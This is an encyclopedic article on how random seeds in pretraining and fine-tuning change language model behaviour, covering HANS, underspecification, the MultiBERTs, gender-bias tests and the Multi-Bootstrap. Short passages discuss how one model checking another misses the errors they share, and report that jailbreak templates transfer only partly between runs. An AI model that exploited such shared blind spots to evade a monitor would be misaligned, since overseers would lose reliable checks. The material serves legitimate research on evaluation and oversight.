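# Behavioral convergence of language models across pretraining seeds

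## What a pretraining seed changes and how two runs are compared

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and training begins from random weights. Training the same design twice on the same data, with different random numbers each time, therefore produces two different models. Researchers study behavioral convergence to learn how much that difference affects what the models do, and whether the effect shrinks as models and datasets grow.

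The random numbers generated from the seed are used in pretraining, the first and often the most expensive stage of training. Software splits a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. At each step, an optimizer shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of text, then repeats this with the next batch. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Pythia models, an open family that much of this research uses, each trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences. BERT, an older Google model, was instead trained to predict hidden tokens in a passage from the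 words on both sides.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet act as an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls all later training "fine-tuning", but work on seeds requires a distinction between fine-tuning and post-training. Fine-tuning, in this narrower sense, is further training of a base model on one task or a small dataset, which researchers often do only to make the model testable. Post-training is the longer process that turns a base model into an assistant.

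### What a recipe leaves to chance

A recipe is everything a developer settles before training starts: the architecture, the mixture of data, the code, and hyperparameters such as the batch size. A pretraining run is one complete execution of the recipe, from random weights to base model, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some step. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) makes much the same distinction between an "artifact", the particular model that somebody trained and released, and the "procedure" behind it. Most published findings about a model come from one artifact, and nobody can tell whether they hold for the procedure without a second run.

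The starting weights are the best-known part of training that a recipe leaves to chance. Sellam and colleagues drew theirs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, with the extremes cut off. The draw has to be random because units in a layer that started with identical weights would receive identical updates and stay identical. Data order is the other large source of variation between runs. Each batch changes the weights that the next batch acts on, so the same text in a different order leads to different final weights. Some recipes add another source, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

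All these choices come from a pseudorandom generator, a routine that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The same generator with the same seed gives the same stream. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for data. One generator picks which source (web pages, code, mathematics) supplies the next document. Two more shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The software then joins the documents and slices the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. The seed and the list of files therefore determine every window of the run.

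What a seed changes depends on the training code, so the term can mean different things in different papers. The Pythia software shuffles documents before slicing them into sequences, so a new seed puts different documents side by side and produces new sequences rather than just reordering the old ones. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, reports that its seed set the starting weights but did not affect the data shuffle. All three of its runs therefore saw the same batches in the same order, and the spread between them is at best a lower bound on the variation between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses separate seeds for starting weights and data order, and finds that changing either alone produces most of the variation in loss. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026)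 compares small Pythia runs that differ only in their starting weights or only in their data order.

Hardware is a source of difference that no seed controls. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a pattern that varies with the hardware. According to Donaghy and colleagues, the same seed even produces three different random sequences on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, point out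 that low-level noise such as these rounding differences can be switched off, with some loss of speed, but cannot be controlled with a seed.

Differences as small as rounding error can affect the final model. In the small networks that Summers and Dinneen trained, changing a single weight by the smallest possible amount led to final models about as varied as new starting weights did. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, however, the intended random draws caused the spread and numerical noise did not. Still, a seed does not fully identify a run, because two runs with the same seed can differ on different machines. Exact repetition takes special effort. Donaghy and colleagues forced every sum into one fixed order so that anyone can replay a training step of OPEN-1B and get the same bits. DeepSeek did something comparable on a larger scale by making the training software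 of its V4 model deterministic, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

### Capabilities, biases and unfamiliar inputs

Whether two runs behave alike may depend on which behavior is compared. Capabilities are the easiest case. A model that knows grammar and facts gets a lower loss, so two runs that reach the same loss on the same text should know roughly the same amount, though not necessarily the same things. Researchers check this by comparing the runs' accuracy on question sets, such as school science questions.

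A bias is a systematic preference, such as favoring the stereotypical sentence in a pair that differs only in a person's gender. Two models can predict text equally well and still differ in how biased they are, because a slightly stronger or weaker association between an occupation and a pronoun hardly changes the loss. Bias test results therefore need to be compared across seeds separately, even when the models agree closely on science questions.

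Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, so what counts as one depends on the training set. For a fine-tuned model, that set is usually small and well described, so a researcher can build test cases that break its regularities. For a base model trained on much of the web, it is harder to say what counts as unfamiliar. There is reason to expect two runs to differ more on unfamiliar inputs, because training pushes them toward the same outputs on the training text but puts no direct pressure on their outputs elsewhere.

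In one artificial experiment, models with similar pretraining losses generalized very differently after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code names, never with coordinates. The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band. Every model was then fine-tuned to compute the angle between two lines that join cities, but each training question used either four cities from the Americas or four from the rest of the world. The median model reached 89% accuracy on new questions of this kind, while accuracy on questions that mixed the two groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss were among the 15 that scored above 30% on the mixed questions,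 so pretraining loss was little use for finding the good runs.

The sevenfold range somewhat overstates the variety, because 216 of the 278 runs stayed in the band that Yang and Park count as a failure to generalize. Six-layer networks trained on synthetic geometry are also very different from commercial language models. But the experiment shows that pretraining loss and accuracy on familiar questions are not enough to infer the rest of a model's behavior.

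### Scores, answers and probabilities

Researchers compare runs at three levels of detail. The coarsest is the total score, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. The seed spread is the standard deviation of this score across runs that differ only in their seed. Van der Wal and colleagues define training stability this way.

Equal totals can conceal a good deal, which is the reason for going down to single questions. Per-item agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. A simpler variant asks only whether both are right or both are wrong. Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, with this overlap:

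| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| A wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The models agree in right-or-wrong status on 72 + 12 = 84 questions. That sounds like a lot, but two unrelated models of the same accuracy would also agree often. With accuracies p₁ and p₂ and independent errors, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), here 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

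κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced this use of kappa to compare image classifiers with people, and called it error consistency. A value of 1 means that the two models fail on exactly the same questions, 0 means that they agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they agree less often than that. When the two accuracies are equal, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) interprets kappa as a copying probability. A kappa of 0.5 would result if B copied A's result on half of the questions and answered the other half independently. In the example, both models score 80, but on 16 questions one is right and the other wrong.

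Correcting for chance matters more as models improve. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items, so a raw agreement of 90% between two models this accurate is no evidence that their errors are related. Kappa corrects for chance, but it is undefined when both models are perfect, since there are no errors to compare. Its maximum is also limited when accuracies differ. A model at 90% and a model at 60% cannot exceed a kappa of about 0.29, even if the worse model makes every error the better one makes. Runs of one recipe usually have similar accuracies, so this limit rarely matters for them.

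Right-or-wrong kappa counts two different wrong answers as agreement, a problem that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) set out to fix in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Suppose that A and B pick different wrong options on 5 of the 12 questions that both miss. They then give the same answer on 79 questions, not 84. Van der Wal and colleagues compute kappa on the answers themselves, so chance agreement depends on how often each model picks each option. If both models use four options equally often, chance agreement is 0.25 and kappa is (0.79 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.72. The same two models therefore have a right-or-wrong kappa of 0.5 and an answer-based kappa of 0.72, and the answer-based kappa tends to rise with accuracy. Kappas from different papers can't be compared without knowing which kind each paper uses.

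Even a correctly computed kappa above zero does not prove that two models share anything peculiar to them, because questions differ in difficulty, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Suppose two models always get 60 easy questions right, and each independently has a 50% chance of getting each of 40 hard questions right. On average, each model gets 80 questions right and they agree on 80, which gives a kappa of 0.375, although the only thing that links them is which questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty in two large collections of model answers, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared. They also note that difficulty is estimated from the models' own answers, so questions that all the models get wrong because of a shared blind spot are counted as hard. A practical workaround for work on seeds is to compare the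 kappa of two runs of one recipe with that of a reference pair, either two models from different recipes or two fine-tuned copies of a single run.

The finest level of comparison uses the whole probability distribution that each model gives over possible answers or next tokens. Goel and colleagues explain that comparing only the chosen answers can exaggerate or hide differences between models. If one model puts 49% on the first option and 51% on the second, and another does the reverse, they choose different answers even though their distributions are almost the same. Models that put 99% and 51% on the first option choose the same answer with very different confidence. Researchers often compare distributions with the KL divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are equal.

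If two runs have identical distributions on a set of inputs, their answers and scores on it will also be identical, but identical answers or scores do not imply identical distributions. Even close agreement between distributions holds only for the inputs tested. In one trial, Yang and Park trained a poor run to imitate the next-token probabilities of a good one on ordinary pretraining text. The KL divergence fell by at least half, but accuracy on the mixed groups of cities after fine-tuning stayed at its lowest level.

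### Shared failures and unrepresentative tests

Whether runs converge matters for safety. Suppose a developer uses model B to check model A, and B flags A's mistake on every question that B answers correctly. If their errors were independent, B would catch 16 of A's 20 mistakes, but with the overlap in the table it catches 8. Goel and colleagues raise the same concern about AI oversight in general, because when one model grades or supervises another, the mistakes they share go unnoticed.

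Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. By a common estimate, N models whose errors have an average correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies are equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent forecasters. Separately pretrained runs should do better than copies, but ten models related like A and B, with an error correlation of 0.5, would still be equivalent to only about 1.8.

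If runs of the same recipe behave differently, test results from one run may not hold for another. This matters when someone repeats the pretraining and relies on the old results, or when researchers study one released checkpoint and draw conclusions about every model made with that recipe. It does not affect a developer who tests the exact model it deploys. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that attack results carry over only partly between runs. The prompts that most often defeat one run's safety training defeat another run of the same recipe nearly as often, but the single attack template (a reusable wording wrapped around a harmful request) that works best on one run is usually not the best on the other.

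## 2019–2020: Equal test scores, different behavior on unfamiliar inputs

In 2019, researchers usually fine-tuned BERT on one labeled dataset and reported its score on held-out examples from the same dataset. On one standard task, that score barely changed between fine-tuning runs, but accuracy on a less familiar kind of sentence varied widely.

The task is natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The usual training set was MNLI, a large collection of labeled sentence pairs from several genres of English.

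### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models do well on MNLI partly by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They counted 2,158 training pairs for which this shortcut gives the right answer and 261 for which it gives the wrong one. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them with a separate rule about words like "not". That leaves 128 pairs to discourage the shortcut.

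Their test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), includes many pairs for which the shortcut fails. One has the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". All the words match, but the first sentence does not imply the second, so a model that relies on overlap gets the pair wrong. HANS also covers two narrower shortcuts, accepting any hypothesis that is an unbroken stretch of the premise and accepting any that is a complete grammatical unit within it. Each of the three shortcuts has ten categories of 1,000 sentence pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer in five categories and the wrong one in the other five. The authors count "contradiction" and "neutral" together as "non-entailment", so they set chance at 50%.

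All four models in that first paper, including BERT, scored below 10% in most of the categories where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. Scores that far below chance suggest that the models consistently applied the wrong rule rather than guessing. The test sentences are out-of-distribution relative to MNLI, where such pairs are rare, but they are plain English and may not be out-of-distribution relative to BERT's pretraining text.

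### One pretrained BERT, fine-tuned 100 times

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Each run made three passes over the training set and could change any weight in the network. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into a label.

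On 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs, which corresponds to an answer-based kappa of about 0.9 if they use the three labels about equally often. All 100 models were right on 6,526 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526. These shared errors make up about a third of the roughly 1,570 errors a typical model made, although some of the 526 pairs are arguably mislabeled in the dataset.

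HANS gave a very different picture. The table lists the five categories in which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Construction | Example (premise → hypothesis) | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Seed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
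| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. → The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. → The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

The spread across seeds was less than half a point on MNLI, but accuracy on the subject-object swap ranged from 0% to 66%. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* had reported 0% for BERT, and a reader could easily have assumed that this result held for BERT trained on MNLI regardless of seed.

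Accuracy on swapped subjects and objects ranged from 4% to 76%, the widest range among the thirty HANS categories, and accuracy varied much less in most of the others. The runs were nearly always right where the shortcuts give the right answer, and no run got more than 4% of the passives right. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore expose failures that all the runs share as well as differences between them. A second fine-tuned copy could catch some of the first one's mistakes on swapped subjects and objects, but it would be almost useless for checking passives.

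All 100 models started from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment did not measure the effect of varying the pretraining seed. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining might make the models vary even more, but they did not test this. The first larger test on HANS came with the MultiBERTs in 2021.

### How to read the spread on HANS

Accuracy in a HANS category is an average over 1,000 sentence pairs of very similar form, which makes a large spread easier to produce than it looks. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variance of a score into two parts. If cᵢ is 1 when a run answers example i correctly and 0 when it does not, then for N examples

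Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) · [Σᵢ Var(cᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)]

The first sum covers examples that flip between right and wrong independently, and the second covers examples that flip together. Zhou and colleagues found that the second sum contributes far more to the variance on their test sets. If the 1,000 preposition pairs flipped independently, each with the observed mean accuracy of 41%, the spread across seeds would be about 1.6 points. The actual spread is 18 points, which is what only seven or eight independent questions would produce. The runs differ in how they treat a handful of constructions, and HANS has 1,000 examples of each, so it counts each difference 1,000 times.

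Other models show the same instability as BERT. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned several models ten times each and compared the spread of scores on HANS with the spread on MNLI, after adjusting for the size of the test sets. The ratio was about 11 for BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard BERT models, and 18 for BERT-large. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT pretrained on ten times as much data, had ratios of 15 and 10 for its two sizes. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining data had a consistent effect on the ratio. The ratios can't be used to rank the models by absolute spread, because each is relative to that model's own spread on MNLI.

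Some of the difference between final models may simply reflect the moment at which training stopped. Zhou and colleagues saw accuracy on a test of numerical reasoning jump sharply between neighboring checkpoints of a single run. But there is also evidence of more durable differences. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, went back to the BERTs that McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned and blended the weights of two models at a time:

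θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

If both models relied on the word-overlap shortcut, or neither did, the blends kept a low loss on ordinary MNLI pairs. If only one did, the loss tended to rise between them. Grouping the models by the size of this rise produced two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Models in the larger cluster used sentence structure but tended to rely on a different HANS shortcut, the one about complete grammatical units. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) traced the difference mainly to BERT's later layers.

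The runs clustered around two ways of reading a sentence, with some models near the boundary. When Juneja and colleagues followed another set of models through fine-tuning on a duplicate-question task, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, while those at the center of either cluster became more settled there. They also found that ordinary MNLI scores differed between the two clusters. The gap was necessarily small, since all 100 scores were within 1.2 points of each other, but it means the test scores were only approximately equal and weakly reflected the difference in behavior.

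### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a long paper led by researchers at Google, turned findings of this sort into a general argument. In the journal version, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model. They call it underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. The argument runs roughly as follows:

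1. Training chooses weights by their loss on the training data, and developers then accept or reject the model by its score on held-out data from the same distribution.
2. In a large network, many different settings of the weights pass both tests, and they do not all compute the same function.
3. Two such functions may give different outputs on inputs from another distribution. Neither the training loss nor the held-out score penalizes this.
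4. Which function a run ends up with must then depend on something else. Some of the remaining influences, such as the architecture, are the same in every run. Others are arbitrary, and the seed is one of them.

This happens even in a model with two weights. Let x₁ be 1 if the words of the two sentences overlap and 0 if they don't. Let x₂ be 1 if the grammar supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct output is 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise. If the two cues always agree in the training data, every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. On the doctor and lawyer example, where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is w₁, which the training data don't constrain.

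The starting weights determine how the trained model divides weight between the two cues. Because the cues always have the same value in training, plain gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step. Their difference, d = w₁ − w₂, therefore stays fixed, and training ends at w₁ = (1 + d)/2. If the starting weights come from a distribution with standard deviation 1, the final w₁ has a standard deviation of about 0.7 across seeds, and the runs disagree badly about the doctor and the lawyer.

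When the same model's starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the value in the MultiBERTs recipe, the spread of w₁ shrinks to 0.014 and every run gives an output close to 0.5. The training data constrain w₁ no more than before, but the runs agree because the optimizer and the small starting weights lead them all to the same solution, which is incorrect. Adding a few training pairs in which the cues conflict would fix this by pulling w₁ toward 0, if training ran long enough for such rare pairs to have an effect.

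Underspecification implies that runs may differ where the training data do not settle a behavior, but how much they differ has to be measured for each recipe and behavior. McCoy and colleagues give an example of convergence in people, who tend to arrive at similar grammatical generalizations even though the sentences they hear as children differ a great deal. For BERT, McCoy and colleagues suggest two remedies, a model with stronger built-in preferences among solutions and training data that cover more constructions.

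D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between the training data and the setting where the model is used. In a mismatch, the pattern that best fits the training data is wrong for that setting, so more runs of the same recipe would be expected to repeat the error. The results on passives in HANS look more like a mismatch, while the results on swapped subjects and objects look like underspecification.

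To detect underspecification, the Google researchers repeated the training with new seeds and compared the spread in scores on ordinary test data with the spread on stress tests, which are test sets built to probe a particular weakness. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty image classifiers with practically equal scores on ordinary photographs. Their scores varied by orders of magnitude more on some sets of blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs. A larger image model, pretrained on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern when only the fine-tuning seed changed. A large spread shows that the training recipe does not determine a behavior, but a small spread doesn't show that the data determine it, since a different optimizer or architecture might have led all the runs to a different behavior.

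### Five pretraining seeds, twenty fine-tuning seeds

D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pretraining seed, which McCoy, Min and Linzen had not done. They pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times per task, which gave five groups of 20 models for each task. If the pretraining seed had no effect, the five group averages would differ only by the chance variation expected from 20 fine-tuning runs.

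Two of the tasks, rating how similar two sentences are in meaning and working out whom a pronoun refers to, included a test for gender associations. For each model, the researchers computed the correlation between its gender associations for a list of occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among the similarity models and from 0.26 to 0.51 among the pronoun models. Every model had thus picked up the association to some degree, but the seeds affected how closely its predictions tracked the real figures. The ranges show the extremes of 100 models, so a typical pair would differ less. A higher correlation means a more regular pattern but not necessarily a larger effect on the model's predictions, so 0.7 need not mean twice as much bias as 0.35.

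The stress tests for natural language inference included HANS. Accuracy on the stress tests varied within the groups of 20, as the earlier experiment would suggest, but also between the groups. D'Amour and colleagues summarized this pattern with F statistics, which compare the variance between groups with the variance within them. They cautioned that their data probably do not meet the assumptions of a formal F test, so the values are better read as a rough indication that the pretraining seed still affects stress-test accuracy after fine-tuning.

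The effect of the pretraining seed on behavior is hard to estimate from five pretraining runs, and more fine-tuning would not help. Even if each group's average were measured perfectly and the averages followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The models are also older and much smaller than current assistants. BERT-base has about 110 million weights and BERT-large about 340 million. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the pretraining at only one size and on one body of text, so their experiment could not show whether larger models or more data would make the five groups behave more alike.

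## 2021–2022: Twenty-five BERT models and the debate over path dependence

D'Amour and colleagues saw from five pretraining runs that the pretraining seed affects behavior, but five runs were too few to measure the effect well. In 2021 Sellam and colleagues, a Google group that included D'Amour, pretrained BERT-base 25 times and published all the models as the MultiBERTs. They gave each run new starting weights and a new shuffle of the training examples, and kept the rest of the training setup fixed.

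Each model has 12 layers and trained for two million steps on batches of 256 sequences from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. One run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Because pretraining takes this much computing, most researchers work from a single published checkpoint. The release also includes 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs, saved every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and every 100,000 steps after that. Researchers can use them to look for the point where two runs diverge.

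The 25 runs all used the same recipe, which approximates that of the original BERT. Google's original dataset was no longer available, so the group used a newer collection that other researchers had assembled by the same method. They also doubled the number of steps and used sequences of 512 tokens throughout, whereas the original run used 128 tokens for the first 90% of training. By these figures, each MultiBERT processed up to 262 billion tokens, about six times as many as the original BERT.

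The group then tested the models on GLUE, a set of English tasks that includes MNLI, and on SQuAD, which involves finding the answer to a question in a passage. They fine-tuned each of the 25 models five times on every GLUE task and averaged the scores. On most tasks the original BERT scored between the lowest and highest MultiBERT, as expected if it were just another run. It beat all 25 at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than the MultiBERTs on SQuAD. The duplicate-question result could easily be luck. Each of 26 equivalent models has a 2 in 26 chance of coming first or last on a given task, so over ten tasks it should do so about 0.8 times. The gap on SQuAD is more likely due to the changes to the recipe than to the seed. On the newer version of that test, the MultiBERTs averaged between 1.9 and 2.9 points higher (a 95% interval).

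### Agreement on single questions

With 25 pretrained models and several fine-tuned copies of each, the group could separate disagreement due to the pretraining seed from disagreement due to the fine-tuning seed. They compared pairs of models that differed only in fine-tuning seed with pairs that differed in both seeds. The table gives the average per-item agreement for each kind of pair. The last column, computed from the other two, gives the increase in disagreements when the pretraining seed also differs.

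| Task | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | More disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence (SST-2) | 97.1% | 95.6% | 52% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 18% |
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 95.0% | 93.2% | 36% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 93.6% | 90.1% | 55% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 91.7% | 90.4% | 16% |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 91.5% | 89.7% | 21% |
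| Entailment, small dataset (RTE) | 74.3% | 73.0% | 5% |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2% | 88.1% | 53% |
| HANS, pairs that contradict the shortcut | 88.3% | 81.9% | 55% |

On familiar test data, changing the pretraining seed usually lowers agreement between models by one or two percentage points. On the HANS pairs for which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, it lowers agreement by more than six points, from about 88% to 82%. Sellam and colleagues conclude that the pretraining seed makes a much larger difference on unfamiliar inputs, which is true when the difference is measured in percentage points.

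The models tested on HANS are the ones fine-tuned on MNLI, and the last column shows that a new pretraining seed raises their disagreements by about 55% on both tests. This suggests that unfamiliar sentences increase the disagreement due to fine-tuning and to pretraining in roughly the same proportion. So the HANS figures are evidence that runs differ more on unfamiliar inputs, but not that pretraining has a special role there.

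Chance also accounts for much of the agreement behind some of the high percentages in the table. The models get about 86% of the paraphrase questions right, and two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on 76% of them. An agreement of 90.4% corresponds to a right-or-wrong kappa of about 0.6. On the small entailment dataset, where accuracy is about 65%, the same calculation gives 0.4. Changing the pretraining seed makes little difference on that dataset because the fine-tuning seed alone produces so much disagreement.

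Fine-tuning noise also makes HANS accuracy harder to interpret. The group plotted five fine-tuned copies of each MultiBERT and found that accuracy on the pairs that contradict the shortcut could vary by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. McCoy and colleagues saw a wider range, from 0% to 66%, without changing the pretraining seed, but that was for one kind of sentence. The 20 points are for an average over all fifteen categories in which a shortcut fails, and differences in single categories partly cancel in such an average.

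On HANS, a developer who wants one model to check another gets a better checker by repeating the pretraining than by fine-tuning the same pretrained model again. The test has only two possible answers, so whenever two models disagree, exactly one is right. If the two are equally accurate, the second is right where the first is wrong on about 9% of the difficult pairs if it comes from a new pretraining run, compared with about 6% if both come from the same run. Even separately pretrained models give the same answer, right or wrong, on four out of five difficult pairs.

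### Gender bias across 25 pretraining seeds

The group's main case study used Winogender, a test of gender bias made up of template sentences about 60 occupations, each with a male, female or neutral pronoun. In a sentence like "The engineer told the client that she would be late", a model has to determine whether "she" refers to the engineer. The grammar is the same whichever pronoun appears, so a model that links "he" to the engineer more readily than "she" is relying on an association between jobs and gender.

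Sellam and colleagues trained five small classifiers, each with a different seed, on top of each of the 25 MultiBERTs to match pronouns with the people they refer to. They froze BERT's weights, so the classifiers could use only what BERT had learned in pretraining. For each resulting system, they computed the same kind of bias correlation as D'Amour and colleagues, here between the system's gender preferences for the 60 occupations and US labor statistics. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation between the two, and 1 means a perfect positive one.

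Accuracy hardly depended on the pretraining seed (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Depending on which MultiBERT they downloaded, a researcher could have reported that BERT barely reproduces occupational stereotypes or that it follows them closely.

#### How much of the spread comes from pretraining

Some of that range is due to the classifiers, since each was trained with its own seed. To find out how much, the group averaged the five correlations for each pretraining seed. The 25 averages had a mean of 0.45 and a spread of 0.11. The group then drew random sets of five from the whole pool of systems, regardless of pretraining seed, and averaged those. If pretraining made no difference, the random averages should have varied as much as the averages for each pretraining seed, but their spread was only 0.05.

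This comparison understates the effect of pretraining. Each random set mixes systems from different pretraining runs, so the 0.05 already includes some of the variation between runs. If the two figures are standard deviations, they can be used to estimate B, the variance between pretraining seeds, and W, the variance between classifiers on the same seed. An average over five classifiers on one seed has variance B + W/5, and an average over five systems from the pool has variance (B + W)/5. Setting these equal to 0.11² and 0.05² makes B about 96% of B + W, the variance of a single system. Because both figures are rounded, the share could be anywhere from about two-thirds to nearly all of it.

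The group also trained 25 classifiers, rather than five, on each of five MultiBERTs. With less noise in the averages, four of the models were closer together than they had seemed, but seed 1 still stood apart. Its bias correlation was 0.571, compared with 0.368 for seed 0 (p = 0.009). The evidence for this difference is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the group appears to have picked this pair from ten possible pairs after seeing that seed 1 was unusual.

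#### Training on gender-swapped text

One way to reduce such a bias is to randomly swap gendered pronouns in the training text, so that "she" appears near "engineer" about as often as "he" does. The researchers pretrained all 25 MultiBERTs on swapped text for another 50,000 steps, 2.5% of the original training. The average bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), and accuracy did not change significantly.

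The runs still differed after this treatment, with correlations between 0.0 and 0.4. The highest of these is well above the lowest correlation for untreated models, so a treated model from one seed can be more biased than an untreated model from another. Comparing one treated model with one untreated model from a different seed could easily have made the treatment look ineffective or counterproductive. The researchers instead compared each model before and after treatment, and found that the bias fell for most seeds.

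### The Multi-Bootstrap

Such before-and-after comparisons are not always possible. Sellam and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a researcher measures a bias of 0.35 in one BERT checkpoint and 0.25 after further training to reduce it. The researcher then applies the same method from the start of pretraining, and the new model scores 0.30. Starting earlier seems to work less well, but the new model also has a different seed, and in the MultiBERTs the seed alone changes this measure by about 0.11.

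Their answer was the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for estimating how far an average score might be off because a study used only some of the possible seeds and some of the possible test items. An ordinary bootstrap treats the available data as a stand-in for the whole population and draws new samples from it. The Multi-Bootstrap does this for seeds and items at once. Suppose three models take a test of four questions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

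| | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The average score is 0.58. To see how much it might vary:

1. Draw three seeds at random from the table, allowing repeats. The draw might be A, C, C.
2. Draw four items in the same way, for example 1, 3, 3, 4.
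3. Look up the result of every drawn seed on every drawn item and average them. Seed A has three of the four right, and each copy of C has one, so the new average is 5/12, or 0.42.
4. Repeat the whole procedure many times, and use the spread of the new averages as the uncertainty of the original one. The group used 1,000 repetitions.

For this table, the spread can also be calculated directly. The variance of the new averages is

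σ²(seeds)/3 + σ²(items)/4 + σ²(rest)/12 = 0.0185 + 0.0191 + 0.0093 = 0.0469

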